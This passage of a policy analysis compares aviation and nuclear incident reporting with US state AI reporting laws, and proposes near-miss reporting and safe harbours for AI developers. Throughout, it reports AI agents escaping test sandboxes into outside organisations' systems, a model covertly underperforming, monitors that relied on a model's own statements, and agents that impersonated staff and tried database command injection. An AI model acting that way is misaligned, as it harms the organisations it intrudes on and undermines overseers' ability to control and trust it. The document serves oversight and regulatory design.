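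The operator must give the same immediate notice of certain serious incidents, most of which need not hurt anyone. They include:

- a fire in flight
- a malfunction of the flight controls
- a required crew member becoming too ill to do their job
- the loss of information from more than half of certain cockpit displays
- an airliner landing on a taxiway or the wrong runway
- damage of more than $25,000 to property other than the aircraft

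A crew can observe most of these events, and an equivalent list for agents could include entering another organisation's systems without permission. California's $1 billion threshold for property damage is 40,000 times aviation's.

The first notice identifies the aircraft, operator and pilot, and gives the aircraft's location, the number of people killed or seriously injured, and what is known about the damage. The operator has to give these details only if they are available, so it can call before it understands what happened. After an accident, it must also file a written report within 10 days, with a statement from each crew member who is well enough to write one. After a serious incident, it files a written report only if the board asks. Many harmless events therefore need little more than a phone call, which keeps the burden of a wide reporting duty fairly low.

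### Preserving the evidence

The duty to preserve evidence applies automatically to every accident or incident that requires notice. The operator must keep the wreckage, cargo, flight recordings and maintenance records until the board takes custody or releases them. Before then it may move the wreckage only to free people, prevent further damage or protect the public, and it should first photograph or sketch its original position if possible. It must also keep its internal documents and memos about the event until the board says otherwise.

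Part 830 puts these duties on the operator, which it defines as whoever causes or authorises the aircraft's operation. Boeing built the plane but was not operating it, so on a plain reading the rule did not cover Boeing's factory records. The board had to get those through its other powers.

Even with these rules, investigators lacked two important pieces of evidence. The first was the cockpit voice recording. The plane's recorder continuously recorded over any sound more than two hours old. Alaska's manual told pilots to stop the recorder after an accident by pulling a circuit breaker, but the crew didn't, and the audio of the flight was gone by the time maintenance staff reached the plane. Investigators therefore could not fully explain why the captain and a flight attendant had been unable to talk over the interphone. They could still explain the blowout, because what caused it had happened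 at the factory.

The second was a removal record that Boeing staff never created. In September 2023, staff at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, opened the door plug so that workers could repair some rivets nearby, which meant removing the four bolts that stopped it from sliding upwards. Boeing's process required a removal record for this work, and the record would have required staff to refit the bolts and have an inspector check them. Someone closed the plug without the bolts during a shift when none of the door team was on duty, and insulation then hid the fact that they were missing. None of the workers whom investigators interviewed said they knew who had opened or closed the plug.

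A duty to preserve records does not help if nobody made the record. The investigators had other evidence, including the plug, which had landed along the flight path, and a Boeing photograph of it closed with its fasteners missing. They could therefore show what had happened, but they did not find out who had done it.

### From the crash site to the recommendations

The board learned of the accident the day it happened. Its team left Washington the next day and reached Portland less than 24 hours after the blowout. The investigators split into groups covering subjects such as the aircraft's structure, its systems and the safety of people in the cabin. Another group went to Seattle to study Boeing's manufacturing.

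The board held a two-day public hearing in August 2024. It also puts the factual evidence from its investigations, such as interviews and laboratory reports, in a public docket, where outsiders can compare it with the board's conclusions. Board members adopted the final report on 24 June 2025, nearly 18 months after the accident.

The board found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow the parts-removal process. The instructions ran to more than 50 pages and used more words to explain when a record was unnecessary than when one was required. Boeing had substantively revised them 11 times between 2013 and 2023 without fixing the problem. The FAA had accepted Boeing's corrective actions, and the board named the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing factor. An inquiry limited to identifying who left out the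 bolts would have missed most of these failures.

The board made 19 new recommendations, 11 to the FAA and eight to Boeing. Boeing had already revised its instructions and now let only specially trained staff start a removal record. It was also developing a design with extra devices to hold the plug in place if someone left out the bolts. Alaska Airlines made dispatchers and maintenance controllers, as well as pilots, responsible for saving the voice recording.

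The main change in the law was a requirement for 25-hour recorders. The board had asked for them in 2018, after an Air Canada jet nearly landed on an occupied taxiway in San Francisco. That plane's recorder had erased the relevant audio before airline officials learned how serious the event was. The FAA proposed the change in December 2023, a month before the Alaska accident, and Congress wrote it into law in May 2024. Newly built airliners have needed the longer recorders since May 2025, and airlines have until 2030 to refit older planes.

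FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) extended the requirement to other new aircraft that must carry a recorder. One group has until 2 February 2027 to comply, and lighter aircraft have until 2029. FAA's *InFO 26013* (2026) confirmed the 2027 date to operators in August. The FAA estimated the extra cost at no more than about $5,209 per recorder. While this inexpensive fix was pending, overwritten audio hampered 22 investigations on the board's list, including the one into flight 1282. The board had also received late notice in three of them.

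### What makes the board independent

Congress created the NTSB within the Department of Transportation in 1967 and made it a separate agency in 1974. The department, which includes the FAA, writes and enforces safety rules, and an accident may expose faults in those rules or in how officials applied them. In the Alaska case, investigators who worked for the FAA would have had to criticise their own employer.

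The board can subpoena records and witnesses, but it cannot fine a company for causing an accident or order the FAA to adopt a recommendation. The FAA brings enforcement cases against pilots and companies. The board's only role in those cases is to hear appeals, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025).

Congress also provided, in the statute as published by govinfo, that "no part of a report of the Board" about an accident may be used in a lawsuit for damages. This gives companies less reason to fight over a report's wording. Injured passengers can still sue and, on a plain reading of the statute, rely on other evidence, such as the manufacturer's own records.

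The board is less well protected from the president. The president nominates its five members, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. Democracy Forward, a legal group that represents former vice chairman Alvin Brown, says the law allows the president to remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Trump removed Brown in May 2025, without cause according to the group, and Brown is challenging the removal in court.

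In March 2026 the administration fired a second NTSB member, Todd Inman, who said he received no explanation (WTOP, *NTSB member says he was fired without explanation by the Trump administration*, 2026). The White House later cited reports of misconduct and misuse of resources (Washington Examiner, *NTSB board member fired over reports of misconduct and misuse of resources*).

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that Trump could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission, another agency whose members had statutory protection (Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The court also overruled whatever remained of the 91-year-old precedent behind such protections, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The NTSB remains separate from the FAA, but its members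 probably now have little legal protection against removal by a president who dislikes their findings. A similar board for AI would have the same problem.

### Outside experts and the party system

The NTSB has only a few hundred employees and cannot keep a specialist in every type of aircraft, so it invites organisations with relevant knowledge to join an investigation as parties. In the Alaska case, the parties were the FAA, Alaska Airlines, Boeing, its supplier Spirit AeroSystems, and unions representing pilots, flight attendants and machinists. The parties supply experts and information, but the board controls the investigation and decides the cause.

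Parties to an NTSB investigation sign an agreement not to release investigative information or offer their own analysis in public. In June 2024 a Boeing executive did both at a press briefing. The NTSB wrote to Boeing that some of what she told reporters was inaccurate or previously unknown to investigators. The board cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation and barred it from questioning other participants at the August hearing. The board said in *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024) that it could still subpoena any records it needed.

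A subpoena helps less when investigators do not know that a document exists. In July 1996 a Boeing 747 flying as TWA flight 800 exploded off Long Island, New York, killing all 230 people aboard. The board eventually concluded that fuel vapour in the centre wing tank had ignited, most likely because of a short circuit outside the tank (finding reproduced in FAA, 2022). Early in the investigation, the board asked Boeing to search for any information on heating in those tanks. Boeing's commercial division replied that it had no data from tests of such heating on the 747.

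In 1980, Boeing's military division had studied overheating in the centre tank of the E-4B, a military version of the 747. GAO's *Transportation Safety* (1999), a letter from Congress's investigative agency, traces how the study surfaced. A Boeing librarian found it during a clear-out in December 1997, and the company passed it to the Air Force, which owned it. NTSB staff first heard of it at an Air Force meeting in March 1999. They asked for a copy and received a summary. They received the full study that June, almost three years after the crash, once a Senate subcommittee had stepped in.

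Boeing blamed human error and an incomplete search. Boeing (1999) also quoted Senator Chuck Grassley, who had requested the inquiry, as saying that investigators found no evidence of a conspiracy to withhold the study. CBS News reported that NTSB investigators told Grassley's staff the study could have pointed them to the fuel tanks immediately, sparing them months of looking for signs of a bomb or missile. That may overstate the delay, because the board knew enough by December 1996 to issue recommendations on fuel-tank heating. The study might have mattered more in 1990, when a centre tank exploded on a Boeing 737 in Manila.

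The TWA case shows that a party system can fail without anyone acting in bad faith. The board relied on Boeing to search its own files, and the people who found the study did not think it was about safety. Anthropic's first search of its own logs in 2026 likewise missed one of Claude's break-ins.

### Caseload, speed and results

The NTSB issued 1,357 aviation reports in 2025 and sent investigators out on 166 domestic aviation cases. In March 2026, WTOP reported, the agency had nearly 1,250 investigations open across all forms of transport. It handles this caseload partly by using a simpler process for most cases. Board members adopted only seven of the 2025 aviation reports, and staff issued the rest under delegated authority. Under an older version of the board's rules in Chan Robles' *Title 49*, the FAA may also conduct certain investigations, but the board determines the cause.

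The NTSB is short of board members. Ryan (2026) reported in August, in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*, that Michael Graham's departure would leave three of the five seats filled unless a new member took office by 2 October.

Major investigations often take a year or more. The board took about a year to investigate the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington, which killed 67 people. NTSB's *In-flight Breakup Over The Atlantic Ocean* (2000), the report on TWA 800, took just over four years. But the board can make recommendations before its final report. It issued two urgent ones 37 days after the Washington collision, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them at once.

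The board says that recipients have implemented 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. The figure for aviation in 2025 was lower, at 68% (17 recommendations closed as acceptable and eight as unacceptable), although 25 cases is a small sample. The board rejected the FAA's responses to 11 of 33 recommendations from the Washington collision, according to Airways Magazine's *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations*. The FAA has refused for more than 30 years to require child seats for passengers under two.

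Even a response that the board accepts may not solve the problem. In 2002 the board recommended that airlines be required to switch off voice recorders promptly after a serious event. The FAA instead issued a notice advising them to do so, and the board accepted that response for airlines and closed the recommendation. Two decades later, Alaska Airlines lost the recording from flight 1282 because the recorder was not switched off promptly.

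### How far the comparison holds for AI

The table compares the aviation rules with SB 53.

| | Aviation | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage that triggers a report | Over $25,000, excluding the aircraft | Over $1 billion in one incident, if a model contributed in a listed way |
| First notice | Immediately | Within 15 days of discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
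| Written follow-up | Within 10 days of an accident; on request after an incident | Optional |
| Official finding on the cause | Yes, published | Not required |

The most important difference is certification. The FAA approves an aircraft's design and its manufacturer's production system, so the board could compare the work at Renton with a written process and years of compliance records. No US agency certifies frontier models. An investigator of the Hugging Face breach could check whether OpenAI had followed its own safety framework, but would have no approved standard for isolating a test. The investigator would have to decide what a careful developer should have done, and the developer could dispute that.

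Accidents are also easier to notice than intrusions. The hole in the plane was obvious to everyone aboard flight 1282, whereas an agent's break-in can go unnoticed for months. Aviation has a similar problem with close calls on runways, because the plane lands safely and keeps flying while the recorder erases the evidence. Pilots can report some of these through the confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System, but the board still loses recordings.

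Investigation speed matters more in AI than in aviation, because models are replaced sooner. An 18-month investigation of a 737 is still useful when it finishes, since airlines fly the same model for decades. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and was publishing research on its successor, GPT-6 Astra, by November. A final report on one model's behaviour could easily arrive after customers had moved on to another. Findings about ignored alerts or badly isolated tests would stay useful for longer, and an AI investigator could issue urgent recommendations, as the NTSB does.

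The hardest difference to overcome is who holds the evidence. After a plane crash, the airline has the maintenance records, the manufacturer has the factory records, and investigators can examine the wreckage. The companies also have different interests, and Alaska Airlines had a strong reason to help show that the bolts were missing before it received the plane. When a developer tests its own agent, it is in effect both manufacturer and operator, and it holds most of the logs. A victim such as Hugging Face has some independent evidence, but only of what happened on its own systems.

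Part 830 defines an operator as anyone who "causes or authorizes" an aircraft's operation. A similar definition for AI agents might help when contractors run tests, because both the developer and a testing company such as Irregular could have to give notice and preserve their logs. Investigators would then have two sets of records to compare.

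## Nuclear power: fast notice, a written causal report and resident inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, writes and enforces their safety rules, and investigates when something goes wrong. US aviation, by contrast, has an investigator separate from its regulator. A reactor's operator must notify the NRC within hours of a significant event and, in most cases, send a written report on its causes within 60 days. The state AI laws require only a short notice, and California gives developers 15 days to send it.

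### The telephone notice

The NRC introduced fast notice in February 1980, eleven months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators had one hour to report any of 12 types of significant event, according to the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule*. Later amendments dropped several of these types and gave operators more time to report less urgent events.

An operator that declares an emergency must now tell state or local agencies first and the NRC immediately afterwards, no more than an hour after the declaration. In all but the lowest class of emergency, it must also switch on a data link that sends readings from the plant to the NRC. For lesser events the deadline depends on the type, under eCFR's *§ 50.72 Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*:

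- **One hour:** staff deliberately departed from the plant's operating limits because safety urgently required it.
- **Four hours:** the operator began a shutdown that its licence requires, emergency cooling water entered the reactor, or the protection system shut down a running reactor.
- **Eight hours:** a main safety barrier was seriously degraded, a fault could have stopped a safety system from doing its job, or a contaminated person needed hospital treatment.

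Operators must report most of these events even if nobody is hurt. The four-hour list also includes any event affecting health, safety or the environment for which the operator plans a news release or notifies another government agency, so the regulator should not have to learn of it from the press.

An operator must also give notice of an event it discovers late, if the event happened within the previous three years. A similar rule for AI would have covered Claude's January break-in, which Anthropic found in August.

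While an event continues, the operator must immediately report to the NRC the results of its assessments, whether its response is working, and "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". The NRC can also require the operator to keep a line open. An operator can therefore report an event before it can explain it. The same rules would suit agent incidents, because developers' first explanations have often been incomplete or wrong.

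### Sixty days to explain the causes

The second document is called a licensee event report. The 60 days run from discovery, and the report must be clear enough for someone who understands nuclear plants but does not know the one in question. It must cover the following, under eCFR's *§ 50.73 Licensee event report system*:

- **Sequence:** what happened and when, and the state of the plant beforehand.
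- **Causes:** the cause of each equipment failure or staff error, if known.
- **Failed components:** how each one failed, what effect this had, and its manufacturer and model.
- **Human error:** the causes and circumstances of any root cause that involved human performance.
- **Discovery:** how the operator found each failure or procedural error.
- **Safety consequences:** what the event could have led to, and which backup equipment was available.
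- **Corrective action:** what the operator plans to do, including steps to prevent a repeat.
- **Earlier events:** any similar events at the same plant that the operator knows about.

The report must also give the name and telephone number of someone at the company who understands the event. If an event is unusually complex or significant, the NRC can require more information in writing.

The FirstEnergy subsidiary that ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio filed one of the best-known of these reports in April 2002. Its title alone identified the failed parts (nozzles through which control rods enter the reactor), the cause (a form of stress corrosion) and one consequence (damage to the reactor vessel's lid). The 40-word report on the imaginary warehouse accident, which would satisfy California's law, contained no such information about causes.

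If nuclear reporting rules had applied to the Hugging Face breach, the duty to list earlier events would have required OpenAI to tell the regulator about the warnings it had between late May and 5 July. OpenAI would also have had to explain, in the section on human error, why staff let the June test run continue. Under a 60-day rule that covered Gemini's break-ins, Google would have had to submit a written report by about the end of September.

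Under the reporting rule, if one pump fails while a backup in the same system is available, the operator usually does not have to report it as the loss of a safety function. But the operator must report a single cause that disables independent equipment in several safety systems, because backups offer little protection if they all fail for the same reason. Anthropic's monitors had a comparable weakness in the Mythos 5 case. They all relied on the model's own statements, so adding more monitors of the same sort would not have helped much.

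When the NRC asked about the telephone notices, several industry commenters said they learned about events at other plants mainly from the written reports, inspection reports, other NRC communications and an industry database, according to the Federal Register (2021). The fast notice is most useful to officials who may have to act that day, while the written report helps other plants avoid the same failure.

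### What the 2026 revisions would change

As of July 2026, the NRC had last amended the written-report rule in 2007 and the telephone rule in 2023. However, it is rewriting much of its rulebook under Executive Order 14300, in which President Trump directed it to speed up reactor licensing.

One NRC proposal would update the requirements for reporting non-emergency events and reduce routine reporting and record-keeping (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). The NRC published it on 24 September, with comments due by 9 November (Bureaucracy Times, *Federal Register Watch*, 2026). A final version is planned for 31 March 2027 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline*, 2026). The first major reactor rule that the NRC finalised under Executive Order 14300 concerned licensing data, not incident reports (gHale, *Rule to Streamline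 Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, 2026). The existing notice rules therefore appear to still be in force.

An earlier plan gives some idea of what the NRC might cut. In 2018 a petitioner asked the agency to abolish all non-emergency notices. NRC staff instead proposed dropping six types, including notices about emergency cooling water and planned news releases. They proposed keeping notices about degraded safety barriers, automatic shutdowns and shutdowns required by the licence. The September proposal may differ.

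NRC staff estimated that the earlier plan would save the industry about $4 million, before discounting, over the remaining lives of its plants. That is under $3,000 per reactor per year over the 1,431 years of reactor operation in the estimate. The figure includes only the savings from dropping some notices and submitting the rest more cheaply, but it suggests that calling the regulator costs very little. Investigating an incident and writing a causal report cost far more.

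The agency has kept fast notice for new designs. Its new licensing framework, Part 53, published on 30 March 2026, contains a parallel duty in eCFR's *§ 53.1630 Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants*.

### Who checks the operator's account

Every operating plant has at least two resident inspectors, NRC employees based at the site. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires the plant's owner to give them office space and immediate, unfettered access to the plant. They can watch work in progress and read maintenance records before anyone has written an event report. No US state posts officials inside an AI developer.

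A separate regulation requires that anything an operator tells the NRC, and any records the NRC requires it to keep, be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The word "complete" covers omissions like the one in Cruise's crash reports. California's ban on misleading statements by AI developers is much narrower.

For a more serious event, the NRC sends a team. It decides the size of the response partly by estimating how likely the event was to damage the reactor core. A special inspection is the smallest response. An augmented inspection team brings in specialists from outside the regional office that oversees the plant. For the most serious events, the NRC can form an incident investigation team from people who have had no significant role in regulating that plant. This team can also examine the NRC's own conduct.

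### How inspectors missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse

In early 2001 staff at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in nozzles that pass through a reactor vessel's head. That August the NRC asked operators of similar plants how they had inspected their nozzles, and it wanted the most vulnerable plants inspected by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator asked to wait until a refuelling shutdown in spring 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but the company argued that past inspections showed the plant could run safely. The two sides agreed that the plant would shut down by 16 February 2002.

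The company's account of those inspections was false. Boric acid from the reactor's cooling water had left deposits that hid part of the head, and staff had not removed them all. In March 2002 workers repairing a nozzle found that leaking acid had eaten a cavity through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the pressurised water there. Nobody was hurt. If the lining had burst, cooling water would have escaped from the reactor, and the plant would have had to rely on its emergency systems to prevent a meltdown.

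The NRC sent an augmented inspection team and told the company to quarantine material from the damaged head. In 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution over its employees' false statements, and juries later convicted two former employees. Both sums exceed the maximum penalty per violation under any of the state AI laws.

The corrosion grew for several years while NRC inspectors were based at the plant. GAO concluded in 2004 that inspectors had known of signs of leaks and corrosion but had not recognised their importance or fully passed them on. The damaged area was also inside the containment building, where staff could examine it properly only when the reactor was shut down. The NRC thought the company performed well, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

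For on-site inspection to work, inspectors therefore needed to know which signs mattered, and their managers needed to check the company's claims against photographs and inspection records. An inspector based at OpenAI might have seen the alert of 27 June 2026 and still accepted the on-call staff's view that the run could continue.

The discovery did depend on the NRC's follow-up to a problem at another plant. Cracks at Oconee led the NRC to question other plants, and its pressure brought forward the shutdown during which workers found the cavity. OpenAI's disclosure likewise prompted Anthropic's search in 2026, but both companies acted voluntarily.

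Davis-Besse also showed a weakness in having the regulator investigate. The NRC had allowed the plant to keep running, so an inquiry into the corrosion had to consider whether that decision was a mistake. The NRC reviewed its own performance, but GAO and the NRC's inspector general also reviewed it.

### Fewer inspection hours from 2026

The NRC is now reducing routine inspections at plants it considers safe. On 25 March 2026 it voted for a set of changes to its inspections. Together with changes it had already made or proposed, these cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The annual total at a typical reactor would fall from 2,018 hours to 1,245, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). Resident inspectors will stay and take over some work from regional specialists,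 and the NRC has told its staff to develop training for that work.

The NRC points to 25 years of improving performance and to inspections that produced few findings, which is a reasonable basis for moving inspectors to more important work. But at Davis-Besse the company's good reputation was one reason the NRC missed the damage, and a lack of findings can mean that inspectors are looking in the wrong place. The NRC kept a team inspection of how plants find and fix their own problems. It will take place every three years, with two inspectors instead of four, according to *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes* by Obadina and Siwy.

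In an 18 September letter to the NRC's chairman, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), the signatories questioned whether the agency had adequately studied the combined effects of its changes on safety and independent oversight. They counted 27 rulemakings under way.

### Reactors have defined limits

The nuclear rules are hard to copy mainly because they depend on licences. Each reactor has technical specifications, which are operating limits that the NRC approves. They state, for example, which safety equipment must work and how long the plant may run without it. If the plant breaks a limit, the operator can usually tell that it has something to report. The rules also refer to an "unanalyzed condition", a term that makes sense only because engineers have analysed the conditions in which the plant is supposed to operate.

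No US agency has approved such limits for a frontier model. Nobody can list every action a general-purpose agent might take, and a developer could argue that an unexpected action was just an odd way of completing a task, not a safety failure. Even a licensed plant with detailed limits can be in a dangerous state without its regulator knowing, as happened at Davis-Besse.

Test environments are easier to define than models. A developer could write down that a test must have no route to the internet and must have a running monitor, and that agents may attack only certain machines. Any breach would then be reportable, whatever the model intended. Such a rule would have covered the open connections at Irregular, including any that a developer found before an agent used them. It would not have caught GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance. It would have covered the British government's tests only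 if AISI had written down what its agents must not do online.

Someone other than the developer would have to approve these limits, because a developer that wrote its own could make them vague. The state laws may already encourage vagueness, since they penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, and vague commitments are harder to break.

Nuclear reporting also relies on a single operator that knows its plant well. Information about AI incidents may be spread among developers, contractors, customers and victims, so Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, suggest collecting reports from several groups. They also describe AI incident investigation and analysis as immature. A developer might not know the cause of an incident after 60 days. OpenAI, for example, did not know the cause when it published its findings on Astra.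 The nuclear rule allows for this by requiring the causes of failures only "if known" and letting the NRC demand more information later.

The table compares the three systems. The AI column describes the state frontier laws and leaves out the voluntary federal practices.

| | State AI laws | Aviation | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic harm; also deception of the developer that materially raises catastrophic risk | Death, serious injury, substantial aircraft damage or a listed serious incident | Emergencies, certain breaches of operating limits, degraded barriers, or faults that could have disabled a safety function |
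| Clock | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois; 24 hours for imminent danger | Immediate notice; written report within 10 days of an accident | Notice within one, four or eight hours; written report within 60 days of discovery |
| Contents | Date, why it qualifies, short description, link to internal use | Basic facts, then a written report with crew statements | Sequence, causes, failed parts, human error, consequences, fixes and earlier similar events |
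| Investigator | None; officials review the developer's report | NTSB, which is separate from the regulator | The operator, with NRC teams for serious events |
| Evidence duty | No specific duty after an incident | Automatic for every event that requires notice | Complete and accurate records; the NRC can require quarantine |
| Official access | No express power to demand answers in California's reporting section | Access to wreckage and records, backed by subpoena | Resident inspectors with unfettered access |
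| Publication | Anonymised yearly summaries in California and New York | Factual evidence, probable cause and recommendations | Event notices, written reports and inspection findings, except sensitive details |

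## Near misses and legal protection for those who report them

Airlines and nuclear plants must report many events that hurt nobody. The state AI laws mostly require a report only after an injury, and Fischer and Presta found at the end of November 2026 that no agent breakout had clearly met the reporting threshold. The case for lowering that threshold concerns near misses, which are events that caused no serious harm but could have under slightly different conditions.

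Wei and Heim distinguish near misses from hazards. A hazard is a condition of a system, such as a test machine with an open internet connection, and can exist for months without anything happening. A minor incident does a little harm and could not easily have done more. A test result is anything an agent does within the limits its testers planned for, however alarming it looks.

Here are five invented events, sorted into these classes:

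| Event | Class |
|---|---|
| An agent deletes every patient record in a mock hospital while testers watch | Test result |
| An engineer finds that a machine used for hacking tests has been online for a month, though no agent used the connection | Hazard |
| A shopping agent orders 40 loaves of bread instead of four, and the shop refunds most of the money | Minor incident |
| An agent tries to switch off a factory's gas alarm because it keeps interrupting its work, and fails only because an engineer changed the password that morning for another reason | Near miss |
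| During a test of whether it can escape, an agent gets out through a flaw nobody knew about and reaches a real company's network, where someone happens to notice it | Near miss |

The escape test is the hardest to classify. Developers can run such a test by putting one sandbox inside another and leaving a deliberate weakness in the inner one. If the agent escapes only the inner sandbox, the developer has a test result. If it also escapes the outer one, the event is an incident because the agent has gone further than anyone planned. The developer should therefore write down the outermost barrier before the test starts, so that it can't later call any breakout a successful test.

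The gas alarm case is hard to classify because almost any event becomes a near miss if one imagines enough changes. A workable rule would count an event as a near miss if no planned safeguard still stood between the agent and serious harm. Only luck protected the factory, so this event counts. It would not have counted if the factory had a policy of blocking agents from its alarms, because that safeguard would have worked as intended. The nuclear rules contain a similar exception for a failed pump whose backup is available.

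A case from October 2026 shows why the definition of serious harm matters. The evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) reports that the agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, for benchmark answers that did not exist. They impersonated Epoch staff and tried to inject commands into the site's database. When Trajectory redirected them to a local copy, they worked out that it was a copy and twice went back to the live site. Exposing the database would have been serious for Epoch but far below California's threshold. Both organisations published accounts anyway, and Trajectory's included a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave.

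### The argument for reporting near misses

The argument has four premises:

1. Near misses share causes with disasters.
2. They happen much more often.
3. Reports of them reveal patterns.
4. Someone acts on the patterns.

Aviation provides good evidence that near misses and accidents share causes. In December 1974, TWA flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's pilots.

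Common mishaps and disasters can have different causes. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the company had taken falling injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe. The panel that reviewed BP's safety called this a mistake, since preventing slips and falls does little to prevent explosions. Counting a model's mistaken bread orders would likewise reveal little about whether it might hide its actions from its developer. A reporting system should therefore select events by the harm they could have caused.

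There is strong evidence that near misses outnumber harmful events, but not by how much. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and less than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. The hospital figures work out to only four or five harmless incidents for each harmful one, so the ratio clearly depends on what people count and report. Nobody has a reliable ratio for AI agents.

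Frequent near misses could also produce too many reports to review. Anthropic's widest search of its old transcripts flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and only four break-ins turned up. Wei and Heim warn that low thresholds can swamp a reporting system and that vague ones let companies avoid reporting. When US rules left it unclear which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. AI developers could report each unauthorised entry into an outside system separately and send lesser events as quarterly totals.

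Reports could have revealed at least one pattern in 2026. In tests at the contractor Irregular, an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each attacked a real website because it shared its name with a fictional target. An official with reports of both could have told every developer to check whether its invented names matched real websites. But reports are a poor way to measure how common a problem is, because a rise may only mean more people are reporting. To be comparable, reports need details such as what the agent was told and what it did next, and California's four-item report requires neither.

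The last premise is the weakest for AI. OpenAI had several warnings before its agents reached Hugging Face, but its response did not stop them. State officials given the same warnings would have had less technical knowledge and no express power to order a fix. Wei and Heim add that AI researchers have not agreed on how to classify or investigate incidents. Near-miss reports would still be useful if officials circulated warnings to other developers, which requires less expertise than deciding how each company should redesign its tests.

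### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

After the TWA crash, the FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA then handed the work to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) accepts confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and others. They can report their own mistakes as well as hazards they notice.

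Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction on 1 June and flies 500 feet too low, but nobody is hurt. The pilot sends NASA a report, and NASA returns a dated slip as proof of filing. Analysts read the report, call the pilot if they need more detail, and then remove names and other identifying information. NASA publishes reports in a searchable database and alerts the FAA and others to hazards, but it cannot order anyone to fix them.

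The FAA may still learn of the mistake from radar records and find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they filed a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have. In this case the deadline would normally be 11 June. The finding stays on the pilot's record.

This protection has several exclusions. It does not cover:

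- accidents
- crimes
- deliberate violations
- conduct showing that the person is not competent or qualified
- anyone whom the FAA has found to have broken its rules in the previous five years

NASA also passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached, so a pilot cannot use the system to escape punishment for flying drunk or causing a crash.

According to Wei and Heim, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) had received more than two million reports by 2023, and roughly 100,000 a year in recent years. They call it the gold standard for voluntary reporting and say it has provided information unavailable elsewhere.

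The US railway regulator copied the system, including NASA's role and the confidentiality, but had much less success. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of them left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would join more readily, because these companies compete intensely and have been reluctant to share details of their models. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes also depend on unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

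### Learning or accountability

A reporting system can help an industry learn from mistakes or help officials hold companies responsible for them. Wei and Heim found that few systems do both well, because people report less candidly to an office that might fine them. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes. Healey (2026) similarly argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that policymakers should tie cyber reporting to its public purposes.

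A study cited by Wei and Heim found that identity theft complaints fell by about 10% on average where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, possibly because the duty deterred careless practices. This supports keeping mandatory reports, with penalties, for events that do real harm. Near misses are better suited to a system designed for learning rather than accountability, and Wei and Heim find a consensus that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near misses.

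California's system partly resembles ASRS because the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and a separate office, the Attorney General's, brings the penalty cases. But the statute lets the Attorney General pass incident reports to other officials, which implies that prosecutors can obtain them, so a company might reasonably hesitate to volunteer a near miss. New York's office is less suited to running a system for learning from incidents, because it sits inside a financial regulator and must consider sending reports to the state's Attorney General.

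### How a safe harbour for developers could work

A safe harbour is a legal promise that reporting an event in good faith will limit the penalty or the later use of the report. GovAI recommends piloting such arrangements while making near-miss reports mandatory. None of its recommendations requires a blanket immunity, and a state could borrow most of the design from aviation:

1. The developer reports a near miss within ten days of discovering it, to an office that cannot fine anyone.
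2. It keeps the relevant logs and sends a fuller account of the causes within 60 days.
3. The office removes the company's name and warns other developers.
4. The state waives penalties for the event, including any for breaking the company's own safety framework, and prosecutors cannot use the report as evidence.

Legal protection for those who report near misses should not cover serious harm, deliberate or reckless conduct, false or incomplete reports, or a repeat of a failure that the developer knew about and had not fixed. The developer should still have to tell any organisation whose systems its agent entered.

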